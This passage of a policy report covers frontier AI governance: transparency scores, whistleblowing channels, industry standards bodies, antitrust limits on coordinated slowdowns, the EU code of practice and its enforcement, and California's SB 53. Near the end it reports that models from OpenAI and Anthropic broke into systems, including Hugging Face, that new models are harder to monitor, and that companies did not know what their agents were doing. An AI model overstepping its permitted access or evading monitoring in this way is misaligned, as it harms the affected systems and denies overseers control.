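Mistral's fall may be partly due to its not submitting a report in 2025. Meta and OpenAI fell even though they did submit reports, which the new indicators might explain. A retreat is clearest when a company withholds information it used to give. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its training in 2024, but not in 2025.

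A high score on the index doesn't mean a company is safe. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, yet METR did not count it as having published the safety framework it promised at the Seoul summit. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, and 36 concern how people distribute and use it. A company can do very well on these 70 indicators while saying little about severe risks.

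The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle of the range. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. Companies that mainly sell to other businesses did better, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

Companies also often publish test results without the details that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model has learned a skill or had already seen the answers.

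### Channels for staff to report concerns

Volkswagen's engineers raised objections to the emissions software with their managers, but didn't go to the authorities. By 2018 the scandal had cost the company about $30 billion, and researchers had linked the extra pollution to an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States. The managers who heard the objections worked for the company that was cheating. A whistleblowing channel is meant to avoid this problem by letting staff report to someone outside their chain of command, such as a compliance officer, a board member or a regulator.

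The Future of Life Institute separately assesses whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Reviewers thought Meta's written policy was reasonable, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising the company. They found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, and recommended that both Z.ai and Alibaba publish a policy.

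Less is known about how staff use these channels. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to become a whistleblower with no protection. Several others thought people from marginalised groups took a greater risk by speaking up.

Publishing the number of reports would be of limited help, because a company with none might have no problems or might have staff who are too frightened to report them. It would be more useful to know how many reports led to a change, and whether the people who made them still worked there a year later.

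Staff can have legal protection even if their company offers none. California's SB 53 includes whistleblower protections, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

### What leadership support changes

The people Ali and colleagues interviewed saw product managers as deciding whether ethics work got time and money. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. All the participants used generative AI at work or were building it into products.

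The managers generally saw themselves as upholding standards their leaders had set, and did not feel free to make independent ethical decisions. Both accounts can be true, because a product manager may be able to refuse a colleague two weeks for a fairness test but unable to move a launch date that executives have promised to investors.

Smith and colleagues found that managers could take some steps without support from senior leaders, such as reviewing outputs with their team or protecting private data. Audits, adversarial testing and delayed launches needed the organisation's support. Some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely where leaders were committed and the company had responsible-AI principles.

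That figure probably sounds larger than the real difference. The survey analysis used logistic regression, which normally compares odds rather than probabilities. If 20% of managers would carry out a practice without support, multiplying the odds by 14 would raise the share to 78%, which is still a very large effect. The survey was not an experiment, though, and companies with committed leaders may also hire more careful managers. Most respondents probably didn't work for frontier developers either.

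The survey and interviews together suggest that a programme without leadership support can still address problems that are cheap to fix, come up early or also make the product worse. It will rarely stop a launch. With support, staff can get money for new data, insist on an audit and sometimes delay a release. Principles also matter more with that support, because a reviewer who cites them can appeal to leadership.

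Leaders can give this support in ways outsiders could check, such as requiring a reviewer's approval before launch or tying executives' pay to whether teams fix the problems that reviews find. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had heard early on that everything would change if the chief executive made fairness one of the company's main targets. Such a target would at least give engineers the number they kept asking for, but a badly chosen one could be worse than none, because teams would work towards it and stop looking for problems it didn't measure.

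## How shared standards are written and what they add

A shared standard could, in principle, set the minimum acceptable fairness score, such as 80% or 85%. For the most severe risks, no agreed number exists yet. Shared standards so far mostly cover how a company should organise its risk management, with much less on how to run a particular test or which result should stop a release.

### From one company's method to a certificate

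A shared standard often starts as one company's practice. Suppose a developer publishes a method for testing whether its filters block requests for help with making a pathogen. Rivals try it on their own models and find that the results depend heavily on how long testers keep rewording a blocked request, which the method didn't specify. A working group drafts a version that gives each tester ten hours, then revises it in response to members' comments until the group reaches consensus.

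At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, so it doesn't require unanimity. National standards bodies then vote on the draft, which passes if two-thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication.

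Companies may adopt the finished standard because customers ask for it or a law refers to it. Someone then has to check that they follow it, which is called conformity assessment. A company can check itself and declare that it complies, a customer can inspect its supplier, or an independent certifier can audit the company and issue a certificate. Outsiders have most reason to trust the independent audit, if someone has also checked the certifier's competence.

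### Why a certified company can release a dangerous model

Management standards cover how a company handles risk: who is responsible, what staff must record and when managers review it. Test standards specify how to measure something, and pass marks define which results are acceptable.

Suppose a company sets its own rule that its filters must block 95% of dangerous requests. Its staff write 1,000 simple examples to test the filters, which block 970, and the responsible executive approves the release. An auditor using a management standard would find a rule, a test, a record and an approval, and could properly certify the company.

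Now suppose a test standard requires skilled attackers to spend ten hours each trying to get past the filters, and the filters block only 600 of their 1,000 requests. The company would have failed its own rule, but it could lower its required block rate to 60%, record its reasons and release the model. The release would breach the shared standard only if that standard set a pass mark, such as 990 out of 1,000.

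Management standards are still useful, because auditors can discover that nobody ran the promised tests or that nobody with authority saw the results. Test standards let outsiders compare companies even without a pass mark. Pass marks are the hardest to agree on, since they require a judgement about how much risk is acceptable and evidence that a score predicts real harm. Anthropic's biology tests could not establish whether the risk was low or high, which suggests that this evidence is often missing.

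### NIST, ISO and the Frontier Model Forum

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. More than 240 organisations commented during about 18 months of drafting, but NIST's staff decided on the final text. The framework divides risk management into four functions: governing (assigning responsibility), mapping (working out where and how a system could cause harm), measuring and managing. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept. Using the framework is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificates.

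In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists 12 risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions. It also drafted a guide to preventing misuse of the most capable models and revised it in January 2025. Six months later, the Trump administration's AI plan called for removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from NIST's main framework. Companies have less influence over a standard when a government agency writes it, but the standard is more likely to change with a new president.

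NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models before release under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, counts these tests among the existing building blocks of a national safety system. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the blueprint would strengthen CAISI but would also copy parts of state laws into federal law and then override the state laws.

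ISO and its partner for electrical standards, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Experts nominated by national standards bodies wrote it, and some of these experts work for technology companies. A company that follows the standard must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any out. Certifiers normally audit on a three-year cycle with yearly checks. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have certificates for some of their services. Each certificate covers only the activities within its stated scope, so customers need to check that the scope includes the service they use.

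Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. It has published technical reports, written with experts from its member companies, on capability tests, thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment. These reports belong mostly to the comparison stage, because they describe members' methods and open questions and leave each member free to choose its own approach.

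The forum also arranges for members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It announced in March 2025 that all of them had agreed to do so. If one company finds a wording that gets past its filters, it can warn the others before attackers try it on them. This may be the forum's most useful work, but outsiders can't easily tell because members exchange most of the information in private.

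It is much easier to establish who has adopted these standards than what effect they have had. Certificates show who has adopted ISO/IEC 42001, and the forum names its members. NIST keeps no comparable register, so evidence about the use of its framework comes mainly from companies' own statements. No published study appears to have examined whether any of the three has changed release decisions or reduced harm from frontier models. Forum members scored higher on the White House commitments of 2023, but this doesn't show that membership had an effect, because companies that already had stronger practices may have been more likely to join.

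Companies certify some services earlier than others, so researchers could use certification to make a better before-and-after comparison. They would have to account for the possibility that certified teams record more of their failures, which would make certification look harmful.

### Proposals for an industry standards body

None of these three organisations can stop a company from releasing a model. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US body that eventually could. He based it on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates US brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency.

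At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test these models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Benchmark scores would determine which models counted as frontier models, regardless of where they came from or whether their weights were public. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if it judged one necessary.

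Demis Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he wanted the proposed watchdog to have a board with a majority of independent members and hoped it could start work before the end of the year. Recent events had made fixed rules more attractive to developers. In June the administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure.

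*Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* (Peers) lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the idea's supporters. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei favoured something stronger, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release.

By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body of their own. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the talks had begun before Amodei's public call for a slowdown. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government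 oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The companies initially preferred to have government oversight. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, citing people familiar with the talks, that the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private body. The effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government took a further role.

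| | Hassabis's proposal, July | Reported plan, September |
|---|---|---|
| Government role | Federal oversight | None |
| Main work | Write and run tests before release | Set standards for tests, incident reports and auditors |
| Own testing | Yes, with federal agencies | Undecided |
| Power to block a release | Yes, once tests become mandatory | Not set out |
| Companies covered | Any with a frontier model | Meta and many open-source developers not expected in the first round |

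The change in the government's role matters because much of FINRA's power comes from law. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, so expulsion can end a firm's business. An AI company expelled by the new authority could keep selling its models. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the plan's enforcement powers remain unspecified.

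The authority could still be useful without that power, especially by certifying auditors and deciding what the companies' earlier promises require. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, says that outside testing needs measurement standards, ways to report failed results and a duty to fix what testers find. An industry body could supply the standards and perhaps the reporting channels, but a duty to fix problems would be much weaker if a company could escape it by leaving the body.

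The authority does not seem to have launched by early December 2026, though the companies' target date has not passed. The White House Accord came five days after the September report, with Meta and Nvidia among its signatories. In December they chose to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, which may take on some of the planned work or make a separate authority less necessary.

Some politicians would rather governments set the standards. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed that NIST write standards for AI capable of catastrophic harm, with independent audits before release. Before the November elections, MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* noted that she could return as chair of the Senate's commerce committee if Democrats regained the Senate. Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would put safety duties for frontier companies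 into law through its AI Standards, with a new regulator and significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that ministers had not published a draft law, thresholds or a start date.

### When safety cooperation becomes collusion

Competing companies that agree to slow AI development may be breaking competition law, even if they all want to prevent a disaster. The main US statute, the Sherman Act, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal without examining their effects. For other agreements, they apply the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

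Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a limit on output. The risk depends largely on what the companies agree to do. Paying for joint safety research while each company sets its own timetable looks very different from a collective decision to slow down. The table is a rough guide to how the risk changes, not a prediction of any ruling.

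| What rivals agree to do | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks and vulnerabilities | Low, if they leave out prices and business plans |
| Write a common safety test | Fairly low, unless they use it to shut out competitors |
| Hold back any model that fails the test | Uncertain, and higher if the delay is longer than safety requires |
| Limit training or slow the pace of development together | High |

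The companies have a reasonable case for legal protection. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so agreeing to slow down together is the most valuable form of cooperation, but it also carries the most legal risk. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, including "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Six days after his essay appeared, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* explains that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down by itself but object to rivals agreeing to do so, which they say would give subscribers less for their money.

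Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. An engineers' association banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. AI companies would therefore have to argue that their agreement helps competition as well as saving lives.

According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, formerly policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the end, and that the law protects restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. For example, if companies test each other's models, an agreement to wait two weeks for the results would be easier to defend than an agreement to train no larger model for a year. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group,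 thought the companies had hurt their case by talking about slowing down instead of stressing shared safety procedures.

Opponents of an exemption reply that the law already permits the cooperation companies need. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, says the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 precedent in which the two federal competition agencies explained that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, has invited any frontier developer with a specific concern to discuss it with him.

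They also fear that an exemption would protect the leading companies from competition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) describes the companies' request as a ruse. Amodei suggested a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad one covering a coordinated slowdown.

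Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many thought guidance from the agencies would help. One preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and published their answers without naming them or saying how many there were, so the survey is better evidence of what the arguments are than of how widely lawyers hold them.

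Antitrust guidance would probably be enough for sharing information about threats, writing tests and certifying auditors. It would be poor protection for a joint slowdown, because it limits only what the agencies choose to prosecute. Private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses, and a court could find the guidance persuasive or disregard it. If a slowdown is worth having, a law that sets the limit would be safer than letting rivals negotiate one, because each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its competitors.

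Government oversight could also have given a standards body some protection from antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that fixed commissions on the New York Stock Exchange were immune from the Sherman Act because a federal agency supervised them. The proposed authority would struggle to make that argument without a government supervisor.

### Slow drafting, company control and weak compromises

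At ISO's usual pace, a standard proposed when ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023 would be ready about now, and the models it had to cover would have changed several times in between. The best reply to this concern is that some parts of a standard go out of date faster than others. A rule that someone independent of the product team must approve each release can last for decades, while a list of test questions may be useless within months. A standards body can keep the rule and let a small technical group replace the questions. Hassabis suggested updating tests perhaps every quarter. That would leave outsiders little time to comment, which could make it easier for companies to control the result.

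Company control of safety standards is an old problem. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep a plastic competitor out of an influential US fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association behind the code and vote at its annual meeting. The plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies could be sued under competition law.

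A developer with closed models could do something similar with a test that open models would fail for reasons unrelated to safety. 李 reports that some people in the industry worry about this kind of barrier, and the French developer Mistral has accused established companies of pushing for regulation that favours them. But those companies have the models, the attack data and many of the people who know how to test the models, so a working group without them might write a test that nobody could run.

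Hassabis's proposal for a mostly independent board would help, but board members usually see a draft late, and whoever pays the staff and supplies the test data has more influence over the draft's contents. US law gives standards organisations a modest incentive to adopt fairer procedures. Since 2004, it has limited the damages a registered organisation can face, but only if its procedures are open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. This limit doesn't cover the companies that take part.

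Consensus can also produce a rule so weak that every member already meets it. Suppose five companies' filters block 99%, 97%, 95%, 90% and 80% of dangerous requests in the same test, and each company supports only a pass mark it can already reach. If all five must agree, the pass mark will be 80%. A two-thirds vote, which needs four companies, raises it to 90%, and a simple majority raises it to 95%. However, a company that loses the vote may leave if membership is voluntary.

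A low minimum standard is still better than none if some companies would otherwise fall below it. Members remain free to exceed it, but they must not agree with each other to do only the minimum. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaning exhaust fumes and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

Lawmakers could avoid part of the problem by having different groups set the test and the pass mark. Companies and outside experts would agree on how to measure what the filters block, and a public authority would decide whether 80% or 99% is enough. The companies could still try to make the test easy, but anyone with access to the models could rerun it with harder requests.

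## The European Union's code of practice

The European Union already partly separates writing the method from judging the result. Independent experts wrote a code of practice with help from AI companies, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether each company has done enough. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it apply to every provider that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU.

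### How a voluntary code carries legal weight

Four articles of the AI Act connect the code to the law.

| Article | What it does |
|---|---|
| 53 | Requires all providers to document their models, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data |
| 55 | Requires providers of the most advanced models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure |
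| 56 | Gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, the job of encouraging and assessing codes of practice |
| 101 | Allows the Commission to fine providers |

Systemic risks are large-scale harms from the most capable models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the Commission's examples, which include biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and threats to fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Utah bill.

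The code specifies which tests a provider should run and who should approve a release, which Article 55 does not. A provider may rely on the code to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55 until a harmonised standard covers the same duties. A provider that follows neither the code nor such a standard must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means.

Article 56, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, required the AI Office and a board of national representatives to assess whether the code covered those duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

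Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as its own text states. The EU's AI Act reserves the presumption of compliance for harmonised standards, although UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) describes signing the code as giving companies that presumption. If a company followed a harmonised standard, the regulator would have to show that it had broken the law anyway, whereas a signatory of the code may still have to show that its measures are good enough.

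If a signatory skips an outside test that the code calls for, the Commission cannot fine it for breaking the code, because the code creates no binding obligations of its own, as the law firm Paul Weiss explains. But the company loses its easiest way of showing that it met Article 55. If it cannot show this another way, the Commission can fine it for breaching that article. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments made in a code into account when it sets the amount of the fine.

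The European Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. UGGC Avocats reports that the Commission also announced stricter checks on companies that did not sign, which raises the chance that someone discovers a breach at one of them.

### Drafting the code

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 participants, including model providers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. The experts led four working groups, whose members could send written comments on each draft. Members had until 30 March 2025 to comment on the third draft, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final version missed its May deadline and came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the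 safety and security chapter is only for those with the most advanced models.

That last chapter borrows heavily from what frontier developers were already doing:

| Existing company practice | What the code asks of signatories |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write one and give it to the AI Office |
| Capability thresholds | Define levels of risk, including by what a model can do |
| System card | Send the AI Office a report on each model |
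| Outside testing | Use independent evaluators, with some exceptions |
| Protection of model weights | State which attackers the security should stop |
| Conditions for halting | Go ahead only if the company finds the systemic risks acceptable |

The code mainly changes who reads the documents. Companies had published their frameworks and system cards openly, in as much detail as they chose. Under the code, they must give much of this material to a regulator that can ask questions about it, but the public may see only a summary.

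### From a company's risk officer to a legal duty

Measure 8.1 of the code, which covers who is responsible for risk, shows how a company practice can gain legal force. Anthropic already has a Responsible Scaling Officer. Of the other 11 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied, only G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role, and none gave much detail.

The code goes further than any of them. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a signatory must assign four responsibilities:

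- **Oversight:** a board committee supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
- **Ownership:** executives, such as the head of research, manage the risks from their own work.
- **Support and monitoring:** another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps and checks on them, and may not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance:** an internal or outside auditor tells the board whether the arrangements work.

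Measure 1.1 requires the company to describe this division of responsibilities in its safety framework, which goes to the AI Office. Article 55 requires the company to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't mention risk officers. A clear division of responsibilities is part of the evidence that the company meets this requirement.

Suppose a signatory also gives its head of product the role of monitor. The AI Office could ask how anyone independent checks that person's decisions. If the company had no good answer and its risk management was inadequate as a result, the Commission could fine it under Article 101 for breaching Article 55.

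This measure reflects practices in other safety-critical industries as well as those of AI companies, according to the Commission's analysis. The analysis identifies Measure 8.1 as the part of Commitment 8 most in need of clarification and provides a checklist for it. But the analysis was published in October 2026, after signatories had already worked from the unclear version for more than 15 months.

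### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 full signatories, still including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 13 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
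| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Nvidia and Z.ai, among others |

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The second objection is legally weak, because the code can't add to the Act. But Meta has a point in practice, because if officials treat the code as the normal way to comply, a company that refuses to sign may have to match much of it anyway.

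xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright rules an overreach and said other parts would harm innovation. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. A company's absence from the list doesn't show that it has refused to comply, since it may also have chosen another route.

Whether a company has signed the code is a poor guide to how strong its published framework is. Stelling and colleagues gave both their highest score (Anthropic) and their lowest (Cohere) to signatories, while G42 and Meta, which had not signed, scored slightly above Google, which had. Because the study scored each framework only once, it can't be used to determine what changed after companies signed. Applying the same 65 criteria to the versions in force just before July 2025 could provide a comparison.

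The Foundation Model Transparency Index allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Between its 2024 and 2025 editions, the scores of five companies that signed the code (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI) fell by an average of 13 points, while the score of Meta, which did not sign, fell by 29. This is very weak evidence that signing helped, because the questions changed between those editions and Mistral's score fell even more than Meta's.

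Anthropic signed the code but still replaced its general pause pledge in February 2026. That doesn't necessarily breach the code, because each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says officials have held technical discussions with providers since 2025 to improve how the companies manage systemic risks. This is evidence of regular supervision, but the Commission gives no example of a company changing a release as a result.

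### Whether companies weakened the code

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, described the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders", according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. She meant this as praise, but two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that model providers had better access to the drafting than civil society did. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected when the third draft made it optional to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, which earlier drafts had required.

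The case for involving companies is that they knew which tests worked on large models and what those tests cost. If no leading developer had been willing to sign the code, the AI Office would also have had to assess each company's own method separately. However, drafters did not have to accept every demand to get signatures, because Article 56 allowed the Commission to set common rules itself if the code was not ready, or was inadequate, by 2 August 2025.

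The claim that companies diluted the code is not very convincing for its rules on governance, because Measure 8.1 asks for more than even Anthropic had written down, and most companies had written nothing on the subject. The claim is much more convincing for the rules on acceptable risk, because companies still set the limit themselves and their frameworks define it poorly.

The drafters may have left the limit open because of a lack of knowledge rather than lobbying. Nobody has shown convincingly how to turn the results of a biology test into a probability of mass deaths, so independent drafters might have done the same. Comparing the successive drafts with the comments that companies sent would help to separate the two explanations.

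Company participation probably made the code narrower and less precise, but it helped bring in most of the leading Western developers. That seems a reasonable trade if officials tighten the code as they learn more. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the AI Office will review the code at least every two years and may issue guidance in the meantime, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027.

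### The missing harmonised standards

The code is meant to serve until harmonised standards are available. European standards bodies draft these at the Commission's request, and a standard gives a presumption of conformity once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. No harmonised standard yet covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

Standards are also late for high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties, depending on whether the standards and the bodies that assess compliance were ready. The amended Act moved most of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

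Frontier developers got no such extension, because the code gave them a way to comply without a standard. But none can claim the presumption of conformity. If the Commission and a company disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, they have to argue from the broad wording of Article 55.

The delay could also give the code more lasting influence. If the standards bodies eventually start from its text, wording that companies negotiated for a temporary document could gain the stronger legal presumption that standards carry. The reviews of the code would then matter more, since they may be the last chance to correct a weak passage before it goes into a standard.

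### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose AI began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, require companies to reduce risks and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

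The Commission can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a leading developer, losing the European market for its main product could cost more than the largest fine. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal discussions and use its formal powers if the discussions fall short. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported them on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

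One group of requests went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, including some in China, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. A separate group covered copyright and training data. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies received these requests, but Virkkunen later put the number at about 20.

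Euractiv explains that if a company ignores a request, the Commission would first send another, and could then fine the company for not answering. Virkkunen said in November that all the companies had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

Break-ins over the summer by models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including one at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, have become the first difficult test of the law. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission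 also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen told journalists that companies had reported incidents to the AI Office as the law requires. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. This lack of awareness is a problem for the code's reporting rules. For example, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, so a company that monitors its agents poorly may have less to report.

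The Act may not cover these incidents. Constantin reports that some lawyers think it does not apply to testing, because it excludes research and testing on a model before the model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may arise from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The exemption is also a weaker defence if the model was already on the market. If a court accepted the lawyers' broad reading of the exemption, the AI Office could supervise a finished product but might have no power over an escape during testing, when the safeguards may be incomplete.

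As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a general-purpose AI provider under the Act or opened formal proceedings against one. Virkkunen said requests for information always come first and investigations could follow. Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission is unwilling to act.

The AI Office's capacity to check what companies tell it may be a bigger problem. In an open letter that Uuk describes, the advocacy group Pour Demain and others argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify those claims, including test results and the amount of computing power used. Lawfare cites an earlier report in which Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030.

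The AI Office has added other sources of information. Mätzler notes that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. The whistleblower channel could be especially useful for revealing incidents that a developer's staff know about but the company has not reported.

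## American laws that make companies follow their own safety plans

American state laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, established this model, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. European officials have broader authority, because they can find a company's safeguards inadequate even if the company did everything it had planned.

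Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that legislators trust companies to design their own precautions because the companies hold much of the expertise, but give officials some means of checking the companies' claims. The resulting disclosures and incident reports should help lawmakers write better rules later.

### What SB 53 requires

The main duties apply to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts later training toward the computing total. A company that used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to refine it would exceed the computing threshold.

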